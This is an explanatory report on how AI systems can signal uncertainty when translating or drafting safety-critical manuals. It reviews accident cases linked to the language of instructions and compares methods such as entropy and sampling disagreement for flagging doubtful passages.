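# How AI should signal uncertainty in safety-critical technical documentation

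## Safety-critical manuals and the task of flagging doubt

Safety-critical technical documentation consists of the instructions people follow when a mistake with equipment could injure or kill someone. It includes aircraft maintenance manuals, instructions for medical devices, handbooks for industrial machinery and the short warning labels on such equipment. AI models now translate many of these texts and draft some of them, and a qualified reviewer normally checks the output before publication. A flag marks a passage that needs a decision or a check from the reviewer. Choosing which passages to flag is difficult, because a model that flags every second sentence gives the reviewer little more help in finding errors than one that flags nothing.

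The choice matters because there is so much text. *Human Factors Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals* (Chaparro and Groff, 2001), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites Boeing's estimate that the manual pages it published in 1998 would stack about 103,000 feet (31 kilometres) high. The maintenance manual of one large airliner can run to tens of thousands of pages.

The technicians, clinicians and machine operators who use these documents differ in how well they can compensate for a manual's flaws. An experienced mechanic can often work out what the writer meant. Chaparro and Groff warn that less experienced mechanics rely more heavily on the text and lack the knowledge to tell when it is wrong. They also cite an Australian study in which 67% of mechanics reported that maintenance documentation had misled them, and 73% reported that they occasionally or often failed to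 consult it. Some misreadings have led to injuries and product recalls.

### One instruction, from engineer to technician

An invented sentence from the manual of an invented machine shows where doubt can enter:

> Do not open the bleed valve until the pressure is below 0.5 bar and the fan has stopped or the lock pin is installed.

Most people would read past the example sentence, although it contains a negation, a number with a unit, and technical terms that need an exact equivalent in every other language ("lock pin" and "bleed valve", a valve that lets trapped pressure escape). It also joins three conditions with an "and" followed by an "or", without showing how they group.

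The instruction starts with an engineer, who knows what pressure is safe and what the lock pin does. A technical writer turns that knowledge into a procedure. How easily the two can talk depends on the company. Chaparro and Groff visited five producers of aircraft manuals. One kept a central database in which engineers and writers entered their names beside each change, so a writer with a question knew whom to call. Another moved its writers' offices next to those of the design engineers. Such contact matters when a writer is in doubt, because the engineer may be the only person who knows which combination of conditions makes it safe to open the valve, and everyone further down the chain has only the written instruction.

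The writer may have to use a controlled language, such as Simplified Technical English from the aerospace industry, with approved words and writing rules meant to prevent misreading. Colleagues then proofread the procedure, software checks the formatting, and the manufacturer locks the text on a set date, usually three to four weeks before release. Later corrections wait for the next revision, although manufacturers can issue a temporary revision when safety is at stake.

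The next step is translation, which industries handle differently. US rules require aircraft maintenance instructions in English, and at the time of the survey manufacturers normally left them in English, while some maintenance facilities abroad made their own translations. The translator of the bleed-valve sentence could therefore work for a different company from the engineer and on a different continent. Makers of machinery and medical devices more often supply translations themselves, partly because the law in many markets requires it.

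Translation software divides the original document, the source text, into segments, usually sentences, and stores and displays the text in these units. For each segment, it searches a translation memory, which holds earlier segments with their translations, and a termbase, a list of approved technical terms with their approved translations. Where the memory has no good match, machine translation or a language model generates a proposal for the target text, the version in the other language. A translator then corrects the proposal, which is called post-editing. RWS's *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025*, a translation company's account of its industry survey, recommends combining translation memory, termbase, machine translation and language model in a single workflow.

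Some workflows add quality estimation, the automatic prediction of translation errors without a reference translation. The simplest systems only score each segment, but newer ones do more. At the 2026 Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation, Guttmann and colleagues presented fairly small open language models that, in one pass, score a translation, mark its errors, suggest corrections and write out a corrected version. An error mark is close to a flag, but it shows where the software predicts a mistake in the translation, and some of the questions raised by the bleed-valve sentence are about the original.

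Once the reviewer has read and released the result, only the technician at the machine can notice a fault, and Chaparro and Groff explain why technicians may miss some faults. Someone will presumably discover a wrong procedure in the first few attempts, but an unclear one can lead a mechanic to do the wrong thing while believing it is right, and the same mistake can recur each time someone does the job. The technical writers they questioned typically counted only incorrect information as an error. Chaparro and Groff reason from the nature of the work and give no counts of either kind of fault, but their reasoning fits the bleed-valve sentence well, because a technician who groups the conditions wrongly has no reason to report a problem.

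### Where language models now enter the chain

Technical publishers already use language models extensively to draft, translate and manage their content, according to *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 white paper from STEMG, the group that maintains Simplified Technical English. The group says the risks include undetected inaccuracies and reduced traceability. It holds that AI should assist human authors, and that responsibility stays with the author or the organisation.

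The 2026 AI in Technical Documentation Survey by The Content Wrangler, a website for technical writers, found that half of respondents use AI tools regularly in their documentation work, 28% use them occasionally, and 12% experiment with them but keep them out of production. About 400 people responded, nearly half of them with more than 21 years' experience. The survey covered technical writing in general, so the figures could well be different for writers of safety-critical manuals.

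In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), language companies estimated that they used machine translation in 50% of their projects, up ten percentage points from a year earlier, and AI in 34%. They use generative AI mostly in place of dedicated machine translation, or for editing and quality control. Only 16% of the companies reported using tools for quality evaluation, down from 28% the year before, compared with 62% of independent translators. These figures are respondents' own estimates, mainly from small European firms and freelancers, but they suggest that many companies have adopted automatic translation faster than automatic checking.

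People still do most of the checking. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* cites the RWS survey, in which 90 to 98% of those who use machine translation or language models do at least some post-editing. Translators have also begun to validate quality estimation systems alongside their post-editing, according to tcworld's *Localization and AI*.

Developers trained earlier translation systems on pairs of source and target sentences to turn one into the other. Language models can also follow instructions and learn from examples in the prompt, as *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (Gain, Bandyopadhayay and colleagues, 2025) describes. A translation company can therefore supply the termbase with the text and ask the same model to flag any passage it could not settle, though these flags may not be reliable.

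Some developers are working towards publishing most translated segments without human review. At the same 2026 conference, Di Rosa and Peszynski presented AIDA Agents, a platform in which separate language-model agents translate a text, rate the translation, post-edit it and rate it again. On their industrial benchmark, 70 to 98% of segments were ready for publication without human post-editing. Another paper there proposed a jury of language models that votes on whether a translation is publishable, meaning free of major errors and of critical errors, which change the meaning in a way that could cause serious harm. In a manual of 10,000 segments, the AIDA percentages would leave between 200 and 3,000 for a person to read. Flags would then determine which segments anyone reads, rather than only where a reviewer looks most closely, and an error in an unflagged segment would go straight to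 the technician.

Some systems also use language models to help the people who read the manuals. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) describes a system that searches the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, and uses a language model to answer a technician's question from what it finds. No one reviews the answer before the technician uses it, so the technician must be able to understand any sign of doubt without help.

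### Four kinds of doubt, and severity

Researchers on translation quality already have detailed lists of errors. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), on machine translation for specialised fields, classes a flipped negation as a mistranslation and has separate categories for omissions, additions, inconsistent terms and wrongly formatted numbers. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) distinguishes a wrong technical term from one rendered in ordinary wording, and reserves "hallucination" for output unconnected to the source text. These lists classify errors that someone has already found. An AI flags a passage before anyone knows whether it contains an error, so its flags need to be classified by the reason for doubt.

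There are four grounds for flagging a passage. Low confidence means that the model's signals, such as a low probability for the words it produced or different wordings on repeated attempts, suggest the passage may be wrong. Ambiguity in the original means that the source text allows more than one reading, even if the model's confidence in its reading is high. Terminology risk arises when the termbase has no approved translation for a technical term or the output departs from the approved one. An unsupported statement is a claim in an AI-written passage that no drawing, test report or other source document supports.

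Severity is separate from all four. It measures how much harm an error in the passage would do and does not indicate how likely the error is.

These distinctions matter in practice because different people can resolve each kind of doubt. The engineer has to settle the "and ... or" in the bleed-valve sentence, since a translator working from the wording alone would be guessing. Whoever manages the termbase handles a missing term, and someone has to check an unsupported pressure limit against the design data. If the software shows only a yellow highlight or a score of 71, the reviewer first has to work out what kind of problem it might be. A severity rating alone is not enough either, because a maintenance manual contains many sentences that would be dangerous if wrong, and most of them are correctly translated.

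### Why fluent errors escape notice

When older machine translation systems made mistakes, they often produced ungrammatical sentences, which alerted readers to slow down. Current models rarely produce such sentences. If one dropped the "not" from the bleed-valve instruction, or turned 0.5 bar into 5 bar, the result would read as smoothly as a correct translation.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how readers respond to clumsy translations and to fluent ones with the wrong meaning, which they call "misleading". They showed five machine-translated news passages to adults in the United States and analysed 89 valid responses. The fourth passage was a good translation for 29 people, a clumsy one for 32 and a misleading one for 28. The other four were good translations for everyone. After each passage, participants rated their trust, then saw a human translation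 and could revise the rating. They reacted strongly to the clumsy passage and were much less concerned about the misleading one, even though they could compare it with the human translation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading passage to damage trust most, because readers would discover that it had deceived them.

The study is a small pilot with only one passage of each faulty kind. The clumsy passage was also not very accurate, so readers may have been reacting partly to its content. They also had nothing at stake. But like them, a technician who does not know the source language can judge a translation only by how it reads. Martindale and Carpuat found that misleading translations were rare, counting 434 among 43,911 segments from systems in a 2016 competition, just under 1%. Even rare errors are a concern in a maintenance manual, because a long run of good sentences gives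 the reader reason to trust the next one.

A reviewer who knows both languages can compare the texts, but fluent wording seems to weaken that check too. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) had 20 translation students post-edit ChatGPT's Spanish version of a short German news text about inflation. The students tended to trust fluent wording even where it subtly distorted the meaning. They also changed wording that was already acceptable. Of the 132 annotated instances, 21% were errors the students had introduced, and another 28% were harmless rephrasings. Eight of the 20 students had no annotated problems, and the participants were learners with modest German working on a newspaper text. A professional reviewer of technical manuals should do better, but also has thousands of segments to check.

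In medicine, where the reader may be a nurse or a patient, Briva-Iglesias similarly concluded in a review of recent research for the 2026 conference that fluent output is not necessarily clinically safe, and that efficiency gains can hide errors and shift responsibility from one person to another. A reviewer who looks for awkward sentences will find few in a current model's output, and dangerous errors may appear in sentences that read well.

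## Injuries, recalls and near misses traced to the language of instructions

The language of an instruction can contribute to an injury even when no professional translator has made a mistake. In several of the cases below, the manufacturer's text was apparently correct, but the people who needed it had no version in their own language or misunderstood the version they had. The accounts come from an official inquiry, a surgical journal, regulators' notices and an aviation magazine. They are not a systematic sample, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is, and none of them links the failure to machine translation or AI. The order of events matters most in each case, because a flag helps only if it reaches someone who can act before the harm occurs.

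### An English label on a knee implant

Between May 2006 and March 2007, surgeons at a Berlin hospital implanted artificial knees without bone cement in 47 consecutive patients, although the manufacturer had designed the parts only for use with cement. Fakler, Robinson and colleagues (2007) reconstruct the case in *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants*, largely from newspaper reports.

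The American manufacturer sold the femoral component, which covers the end of the thigh bone, in two versions, one for use with cement and one for use without. The hospital began using the product in May 2006. Packages of the cemented version had the English label "non-modular cemented". "Non-modular" describes how the part is built, but hospital staff translated the full label as "non-cemented" or "without cement". They put the packages on the shelves for cementless parts, and surgeons implanted the parts without cement.

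Several things could have stopped the error after that. The manufacturer had put a German instruction inside each package. One of its representatives attended knee operations at the hospital and advised the surgeons on the new product. The hospital's spokesperson said the parts went onto the wrong shelves despite the representative's continuing supervision. Fakler and colleagues think the company may have misinformed its own representative. One version also has a porous surface and the other a smooth one, but neither the theatre staff nor the surgeons noticed the difference.

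Staff discovered the error about a year later, when a sticker with the German for "without cement" appeared on packages of the cementless version and they realised that they had been using the other version without cement too. By the time Fakler and colleagues wrote, 30 patients had undergone another operation, four were waiting for one, and 13 had reported no complaints.

An AI model could have flagged this label as ambiguous. The manufacturer meant "non-" to apply only to "modular", but a hurried reader can apply it to "cemented" as well. The manufacturer could have resolved the ambiguity immediately, and changing the order to "cemented, non-modular" would have removed most of the risk. However, a model would have flagged the label only if someone had run it through a translation or checking tool before printing, and the manufacturer shipped it in English. The hospital staff translated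 it themselves and had no doubts about its meaning.

The German instruction did not help either, presumably because staff sorted the packages by what they could read on the outside. Fakler and colleagues note that German law required product information in German, but not specifically on the packaging. They recommend clear labels in the language of the country on every container and wrapping. The manufacturer reported no serious adverse events in 15 years of distribution in Germany. If the earlier packages had the same label, other hospitals must have read it correctly, so the wording alone cannot explain what happened in Berlin. Still, the 47 operations are an example of the repeated, confident misreading that Chaparro and Groff feared in aircraft maintenance.

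### The missing French guide at Épinal

The staff at the Jean Monnet hospital in Épinal, in eastern France, had no user guide in French. The consequences were much worse than in Berlin, but it is harder to tell how much language contributed to them.

In May 2004 the hospital changed its radiotherapy for prostate cancer to make fuller use of planning software it had owned since 2000. It switched from static wedges, which reduce the radiation reaching the rectum and bladder, to dynamic ones, which do the same with moving parts. The switch required different settings for calculating the radiation's intensity, and for some patients the staff did not change them. Bourguignon (2021) describes the result as treatment planned for dynamic wedges but delivered in static mode, with doses 20 to 30% too high.

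According to ASN, France's nuclear safety authority, 24 of the 99 patients treated under the new protocol up to August 2005 received such an overdose. Twelve developed severe complications, including tissue damage and bleeding that required repeated transfusions, and ten died as a result.

The official inquiry, *Enquête sur l'accident de radiothérapie d'Epinal* (Wack and Lalande, 2007), counts 23 overdosed patients and gives several causes. It first cites two checks that the hospital had dropped, an independent calculation of the machine's output and a measurement of the dose that patients actually received. Both had to be adapted to work with the dynamic wedges, and nobody had done this. Wack and Lalande write that the error could have been corrected at this stage if the checks had remained in place. They also found that the hospital had not prepared the change or written down the new protocol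 in advance, and that the software's design could not prevent this type of error.

According to Wack and Lalande, the operators who ran the treatments had no user guide in French suited to their daily practice. Two of the seven operators learned the new procedure from individual demonstrations, one correct and one containing a mistake. One of them then taught two colleagues and the other taught three, and all five faithfully reproduced what they had learned. Three or four of the seven therefore learned the wrong procedure, depending on which of the two had seen the faulty demonstration. Wack and Lalande do not hold the operators responsible.

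With a written guide, each operator could have checked a colleague's explanation against it, so its absence probably helped the mistake spread. But this was a contributing cause, not the main one. Wack and Lalande attribute the accident to the person in charge of quality assurance, who neglected its basics, and to the department's organisation, which did not catch the failure. ASN's later account mentions misuse of the software and poor understanding of the treatment protocols, but not the guide. The inquiry's phrase also covers more than language, because a literal French translation of the software manual might not have suited the operators' daily practice.

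Other publications on radiotherapy safety have a similar emphasis. Bourguignon's lessons from the accident include written procedures, staff training and a check of the whole treatment chain before a department starts using a new method. In the International Commission on Radiological Protection's guidance, *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies*, Ortiz Lopez, Cosset and colleagues (2009) warn hospitals against replacing proper training with a short demonstration. Where existing checks do not work with a new technology, they recommend designing new tests or adapting the old ones. They also hold manufacturers responsible for supplying the correct accompanying documents.

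A flag would probably not have prevented the overdoses. There was no French draft to flag. If the hospital had used an AI model to write a guide, and the model had flagged the step about the settings because a mistake there could kill, the question would have gone to the hospital's only radiation physicist, who also worked for a private clinic. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'éthique médicale en question au procès des surirradiés d'Épinal*, a report on the later trial, says that he had trained the operators orally, so the faulty demonstration seems to have been his own. He might have noticed the mistake on seeing it in writing, but he might also have approved it. Measuring the dose in the patient would have provided a check that did not depend on his understanding of the procedure.

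The treatments continued for more than a year before anyone stopped them. The first symptoms appeared in January 2005, and Bourguignon writes that the patients' own doctors and the radiotherapists played them down until a gastroenterologist in Nancy raised the alarm. One of the radiotherapists and the physicist found the error that summer by reviewing the files. In January 2013 a Paris court sentenced two radiotherapists and the physicist to four years in prison, 30 months of it suspended, according to GAENA's *L'accident de radiothérapie d'Epinal* (2026), a summary by a French association of retired nuclear researchers. The convictions included involuntary homicide.

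### Missing Italian text and a wrong German label

In March 2025 the American company Defibtech began recalling an automated external defibrillator, a device that delivers an electric shock to restore a normal heartbeat, because it had reached Switzerland without an Italian translation. Swiss rules require labels and instructions in German, French and Italian. The US FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Lifeline ECG* (2025) covers a single unit and mentions no injury. The company emailed its customers operator guides in all three languages and asked them to keep the guides with the device.

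Checking the contents of the box against a list of the languages required in each market would have revealed this error, without any estimate of a model's uncertainty. The FDA classified the cause as "process control", which is consistent with that reading. A system that checks every sentence for doubtful wording can still miss an omitted document, because it can only flag text that is present.

The second notice comes closer to a translation error. DePuy, a maker of orthopaedic implants, reported a wrong label in the German version of the surgical technique for its LCS knee, the instructions surgeons follow to implant it. BfArM, the German regulator for medical devices, published the notice in English as *Urgent Safety Notice for the LCS knee system with HP-instruments, DePuy*. It describes the error in one sentence, gives no cause and doesn't mention injuries. A translator may have chosen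 the wrong word, or someone may equally have attached a correctly translated label to the wrong part of a drawing. A flag on doubtful wording could have caught only the first kind of mistake.

The DePuy case is also the only one of these in which a published translation may have been wrong. At Épinal and in the Defibtech recall, users lacked a text in their own language. The Berlin label was untranslated and misread, and in two aviation examples technicians misread English text.

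### Misread English in aircraft maintenance

A Japanese operator's aircraft flew for five days without batteries for the auxiliary system that helps open its emergency exit doors. Maintenance staff had replaced the battery cases, and seven of the eight new cases were empty. A second mechanic should have checked for the batteries but had reportedly misread the English manual. *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine *AeroSafety World*, takes the case from a report by the International Federation of Airworthiness.

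Here the check meant to catch someone else's mistake failed because of the misreading. Whether a flag would have helped depends on the passage's wording, which the article does not quote. If the instruction was ambiguous, a flag could have prompted the manufacturer to rewrite it for every airline using the manual, but if it was clear and the mechanic's English was weak, a pre-publication check of the wording would have found nothing wrong. A Japanese translation might have helped in either case, if the translator understood the instruction correctly.

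The other example is an anecdote that AeroSafety World quotes from a 1996 article by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. A service bulletin "proscribed" (prohibited) a maintenance procedure, but a technician took the word to mean "prescribed" and carried out the procedure. ICAO introduced the story with "anecdotal evidence suggests", so it illustrates how such a mistake could happen but should not count as a documented incident.

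The example is still useful because the sentence would pass all four tests for doubt. "Proscribed" has one meaning, which a translation model would probably get right. It isn't a technical term, so no termbase entry is missing, and the prohibition presumably had a sound engineering basis. The danger is that a reader may not know the word and may take it for "prescribed", which is more common, differs by one letter and means nearly the opposite. Simplified Technical English is meant to keep such words out, and "do not do this procedure" would be much harder to misread. A correct translation would also remove the problem, since the words for "forbidden" and "required" look quite different in most languages. An AI that checks English manuals would therefore need to consider how a reader with limited English might understand a sentence, as well as whether the sentence is correct.

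### How mechanics notice language errors

In the mid-2000s, Drury, Ma and Marin of the University at Buffalo studied how often mechanics misunderstand English instructions and how they discover the mistake, questions that single cases cannot answer. The work was for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By then, major airlines were contracting out about half of their maintenance, and contract maintenance was growing fastest outside the United States. Krebs writes in *Aviation Maintenance Human Factors Program Review FY05* that the FAA wanted to know whether staff with varying abilities in English as a foreign language "are more inclined to commit an error" than native speakers.

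The researchers surveyed 941 maintenance staff at 19 sites in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States. They asked about seven scenarios of language error, held group discussions and tested how well staff understood task cards, the sheets that set out the steps of a maintenance job. Three scenarios turned out to be the most frequent:

- An employee could not speak English well enough to do the job adequately.
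- An employee did not realise that the person they were speaking to had limited English.
- An employee did not fully understand a written document in English, such as a manual or a work card.

Only the last of these concerns written instructions, so flags in manuals could address just part of the problem. For the Asian part of *Language error in aviation maintenance*, Drury and Ma (2005) questioned 254 staff at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries, who reported that four of the seven scenarios occurred four or five times a year.

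Most of the language errors staff described did not reach the aircraft. According to AeroSafety World's summary of the full study, they most often came to light when the mechanic or inspector asked for help or clarification, or looked perplexed. Both usually happened early in the job, well before anyone had made a maintenance error or released the aircraft for service. The researchers therefore regarded language errors as a "potential problem".

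That finding is only partly reassuring, because staff can report a language error in a survey only if someone noticed it. A mechanic who misreads a sentence but feels sure of its meaning won't ask for help or look puzzled. The Berlin hospital staff were apparently sure of their reading for most of a year, and the technician in ICAO's anecdote had no reason to hesitate. The same is true of someone reading a fluent mistranslation. A good flag would prompt a reviewer to question the wording before the text reaches such readers.

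The researchers associated language errors with complex instructions, badly designed documents in English, time pressure, and readers with limited English who did not know the task well. Most of these conditions are familiar from other work on human error. Staff thought errors were less likely when the mechanic knew the job, when the document was well designed and used the same terms as other documents, or when it was in the mechanic's own language. Pointing at the aircraft also helped, for instance to show a colleague which area to inspect. Younger staff and better readers experienced fewer language errors.

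### Translation in the comprehension test

The task-card test compared several ways of helping staff understand written instructions. Some participants received a card in Simplified English, an earlier version of Simplified Technical English. Others had a glossary in their own language, a bilingual coach, or a translated card.

Only translation had a consistent and statistically significant benefit. Neither the glossary nor the coach produced a significant improvement, although maintenance companies commonly used both. Simplified English had no consistent effect on non-native speakers outside the United States. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that it helped non-native speakers in the United States. They suggested that it may be less useful where most people around the reader speak another language.

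Partial translation, with the technical terms left in English, worked as well as full translation. The mechanics presumably knew many of those terms already from parts lists, markings on the aircraft and other manuals. This suggests that when an AI translator cannot find an approved equivalent for a term, it could keep the English word and flag it instead of guessing. However, the mechanics worked with English documents every day, so the result may not apply to a factory operator or a patient who has never seen the English term.

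The benefit was modest in the part of the study for which Drury and Ma give a figure. Readers of the Chinese translation worked about 10% faster. Participants tended to slow down for text they found difficult and keep their accuracy constant, so translation saved time there but did not clearly prevent mistakes. Saving time may also prevent mistakes in practice, because a mechanic under time pressure cannot always slow down for a difficult sentence, but the Chinese results do not test that directly.

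Although translation had done best in the test, the researchers also recommended training staff in written and spoken English, designing documents well and teaching people to recognise signs of poor communication. Cost may have limited how much the industry could rely on translation. Philip Shawcross of the International Civil Aviation English Association told AeroSafety World in 2007 that translation was "costly and slow", and that computer-assisted translation of technical texts was still far from reliable. The industry was translating fewer documents from English at the time.

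Language models have since made translation quick and cheap, so maintenance companies can now give mechanics the kind of help that worked best in the Buffalo test. The translated cards in that test were presumably accurate, though. A mechanic who reads a machine-translated card in their own language may work faster and ask fewer questions, which were one of the main ways staff had discovered language errors. If the card contains a wrong instruction, someone has to find it before the mechanic starts work.

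## Measuring a model's doubt about its own wording

Measuring how confident a language model was when it wrote an instruction can help catch errors before a mechanic follows it. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The model has low confidence in a passage when it spreads the probability over several candidate tokens, or when repeated runs produce different sentences.

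A model can have low confidence in a correct word. German has at least two good words for "lock pin", *Sicherungsstift* and *Sperrstift*, so a model that splits its probability evenly between them is unsure even though either choice is right. If its training texts paired "lock pin" with *Splint*, the German for a cotter pin, it may choose that word with near certainty and be wrong. A cotter pin is a thin split pin that keeps a fastening from working loose, and it would probably be too weak if the lock pin in the bleed-valve instruction is there to hold the fan still.

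### The probability of a single word

Suppose a model is translating the bleed-valve instruction into German and has reached "lock pin". It gives *Sicherungsstift* a probability of 0.5, and *Sperrstift* and *Splint* 0.25 each. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

The simplest measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that the model chose:

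surprisal = −log₂ p(chosen token)

*Sicherungsstift* has a surprisal of 1 bit and *Splint* 2 bits. The model might give the "0,5" in the pressure limit a probability of 0.97, which corresponds to a surprisal of only 0.04 bits.

Surprisal ignores how the model distributed the rest of the probability. Entropy takes in the whole distribution by averaging the surprisal of every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability:

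H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

For the three candidates, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the model had split the other half of the probability among 50 words at 0.01 each, the surprisal of *Sicherungsstift* would still be 1 bit, but the entropy would rise to 3.8 bits.

A flag has to cover a phrase or a sentence, so the software must combine the values for single tokens. Averaging them can hide a single uncertain word. In a translation of 25 tokens, with one at 2 bits and the rest at 0.04, the average surprisal is about 0.12 bits, so the sentence looks easy. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses the highest entropy within a span instead. The maximum suits instructions better, because a single wrong word or digit can make a step dangerous.

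Neither surprisal nor entropy can distinguish a choice between synonyms from a choice between two different parts. In the example, half of the model's uncertainty about *Sicherungsstift* comes from *Sperrstift*, which would be just as correct.

### Finding errors from inside translation models

In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such signals point to real errors. They computed ten signals from the probabilities and internal activity of three open models translating in 12 language directions. They then compared the signals with the words that human translators had corrected or marked as wrong.

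One signal was the variance of surprisal under Monte Carlo dropout. The software computed the surprisal of each word ten times, switching off a random part of the network each time. If the surprisal changes a lot between runs, the model's preference for that word is unstable. For comparison, Sarti and colleagues included xCOMET, a separate model trained on human error annotations. They scored all the methods by average precision, which summarises how many of the marked words are real errors as the threshold for marking varies. Marking words at random gives an average precision equal to the share of wrong words in the text.

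| Signal | Wikipedia texts (mBART-50) | Mixed texts (Aya23) | Social posts and biomedical abstracts (NLLB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Dropout variance | 0.47 | not tested | 0.26 |
| xCOMET-XXL, standard labels | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| xCOMET-XXL, error probabilities | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Human editors, average | not available | not available | 0.28 |

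The internal signals beat random marking on every set of texts, but not by much. For Aya23, the only general-purpose language model of the three, entropy scored twice as high as random marking but still reached only 0.10. Signals from the models' attention, which show how widely a model draws on the preceding text, were barely better than chance.

The best internal signals performed as well as the trained model, xCOMET, in its standard form. In this form, 51 to 60% of the words xCOMET marked in the English–Italian Wikipedia texts were real errors, but it found only 26 to 32% of the errors. Sarti and colleagues warn that translators who assume such marks are complete may overlook the rest. They improved the results by replacing xCOMET's yes-or-no labels with the probability it assigned to any kind of error, which let them choose their own threshold.

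The low scores are partly due to disagreement among human editors. Six professional editors corrected the same biomedical and social texts, and when Sarti and colleagues used each editor's changes to predict the others', the average score was only 0.28. Some of the "errors" must therefore be matters of taste, like the harmless rephrasings by Mihalache and Varela Salinas's students. Dropout variance correlated better with the corrections as more editors' changes were included, so it may be better at finding words that several people would change than at predicting one editor's habits. The scores for all three sets don't distinguish a changed pressure limit from a change of style.

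### Ten translations of the same instruction

Another approach is to ask the model for the same translation several times, with random sampling switched on, and measure how far the results disagree. The software counts how often each distinct translation c occurs among K samples, turns the counts into shares p(c), and computes

U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

Dividing by log K keeps the result between 0, when all samples are identical, and 1, when they all differ.

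Exact comparison, like entropy, treats synonyms as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the samples by meaning before counting them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto" when asked for the capital of Canada. Grouping reduces these four answers to three meanings, all of them wrong.

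*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other, and puts two answers in the same group only if the implication holds both ways. The share of group k is the number of samples in it divided by K, and the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

which *HalluScan* also divides by log K. The two-way check matters for safety limits. "Do not open the valve until the pressure is below 0.5 bar" implies that nobody should open it above 5 bar, but a limit of 5 bar does not rule out opening it at 3. A one-way check could put both limits in the same group.

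The table applies both measures to ten German translations that differ only in the word for "lock pin".

| Ten samples | Wrong samples | Disagreement by exact wording | Disagreement by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 *Sicherungsstift*, 5 *Sperrstift* | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 *Sicherungsstift*, 3 *Sperrstift*, 2 *Splint* | 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 10 *Splint* | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, grouping the translations by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits, and dividing by log₂ 10 = 3.32 gives 0.22. Grouping by meaning removes the false alarm in the top row and leaves a signal in the middle one. In the bottom row, both measures are 0 although every translation names the wrong part. A reviewer who checked only the sentences where translations disagree would skip this one, and taking more samples would not help, because the model would keep producing the same word.

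The grouping can also go wrong. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. This works across languages, but it would probably put two versions of a 24-word instruction in the same group even if one said "0.5" and the other "5". The method has at least proved practical for translation, where *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 50 English translations of each Chinese sentence and grouped them by meaning.

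### Disagreement as a warning in network commands

The clearest recent test of sampling on technical text comes from computer networking. In the test, a language model turns an operator's plain-English description of a task into a command for a network switch. One character can matter in these commands, as it can in a maintenance manual. A command ending in "mac-limit 10" lets a port accept ten device addresses, while one ending in "mac-limit 1" allows only one, yet the two commands are 93% alike by a standard measure of word overlap.

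In *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (September 2026), Alsamarneh and Alhussein trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 941 requests paired with their correct commands. They tested it on 198 other requests, many of them deliberately vague. For each request, they sampled 5, 10 or 30 commands and calculated U by exact comparison. They counted a command as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The model got about 20% right when given only the request, and 67% when also given a template of the command.

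Requests with more disagreement tended to have fewer correct answers. The rank correlation between disagreement and accuracy was between −0.25 and −0.40 in most conditions, and between −0.52 and −0.59 with the template. Withholding the most uncertain commands, rather than random ones, lowered the error rate among accepted commands, averaged over every possible cut-off, by 26 to 45%. Five samples worked nearly as well as 30 and cost 83% less.

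The confidence score, 1 − U, was far too high. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.56 to 0.59 without the template and still about 0.27 with it. Only about a fifth of the commands were right without the template, so the typical score in that case must have been close to 80%. Alsamarneh and Alhussein explain that agreement between samples cannot reveal errors the model makes consistently, as in the bottom row of the *Splint* example. They recommend using disagreement to decide which commands an operator should review first, but not to release commands automatically.

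Some features of the experiment probably widened the gap. The researchers used a low sampling temperature, 0.3, which makes samples more alike and so raises the score. Exact matching also counts an equivalent command as wrong. But the main result should carry over to manuals, because it follows from how the measure works. A reviewer with time for 500 of 10,000 segments can reasonably start with the 500 whose samples disagree most, though agreement among samples doesn't establish that the other 9,500 are safe.

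Alsamarneh and Alhussein also calculated entropy for each word, taking the highest value among its tokens. They averaged it separately for fixed command words and for values the operator must supply, such as a port number. Entropy on the values rose when the request left them out, with a correlation of 0.85 when the model had the template and 0.43 to 0.54 otherwise. Entropy on the command words rose when the request described the task unclearly, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.54. If a manual's entropy were split in a similar way, the reviewer could see whether the doubt concerns a number or the action.

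### Confidence stated in words

A much simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "fairly certain". The model generates "95% sure" token by token, like any other text, so the figure need not match the probabilities it assigned to the translation.

A model's stated confidence in a phrase may not apply to the wording it finally uses. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) examines the reasoning that some models write out before translating. In one of its examples, a model chooses a Spanish phrase for "pretending to listen" and writes "I'm confident in this phrasing", but then uses a different phrase in the translation.

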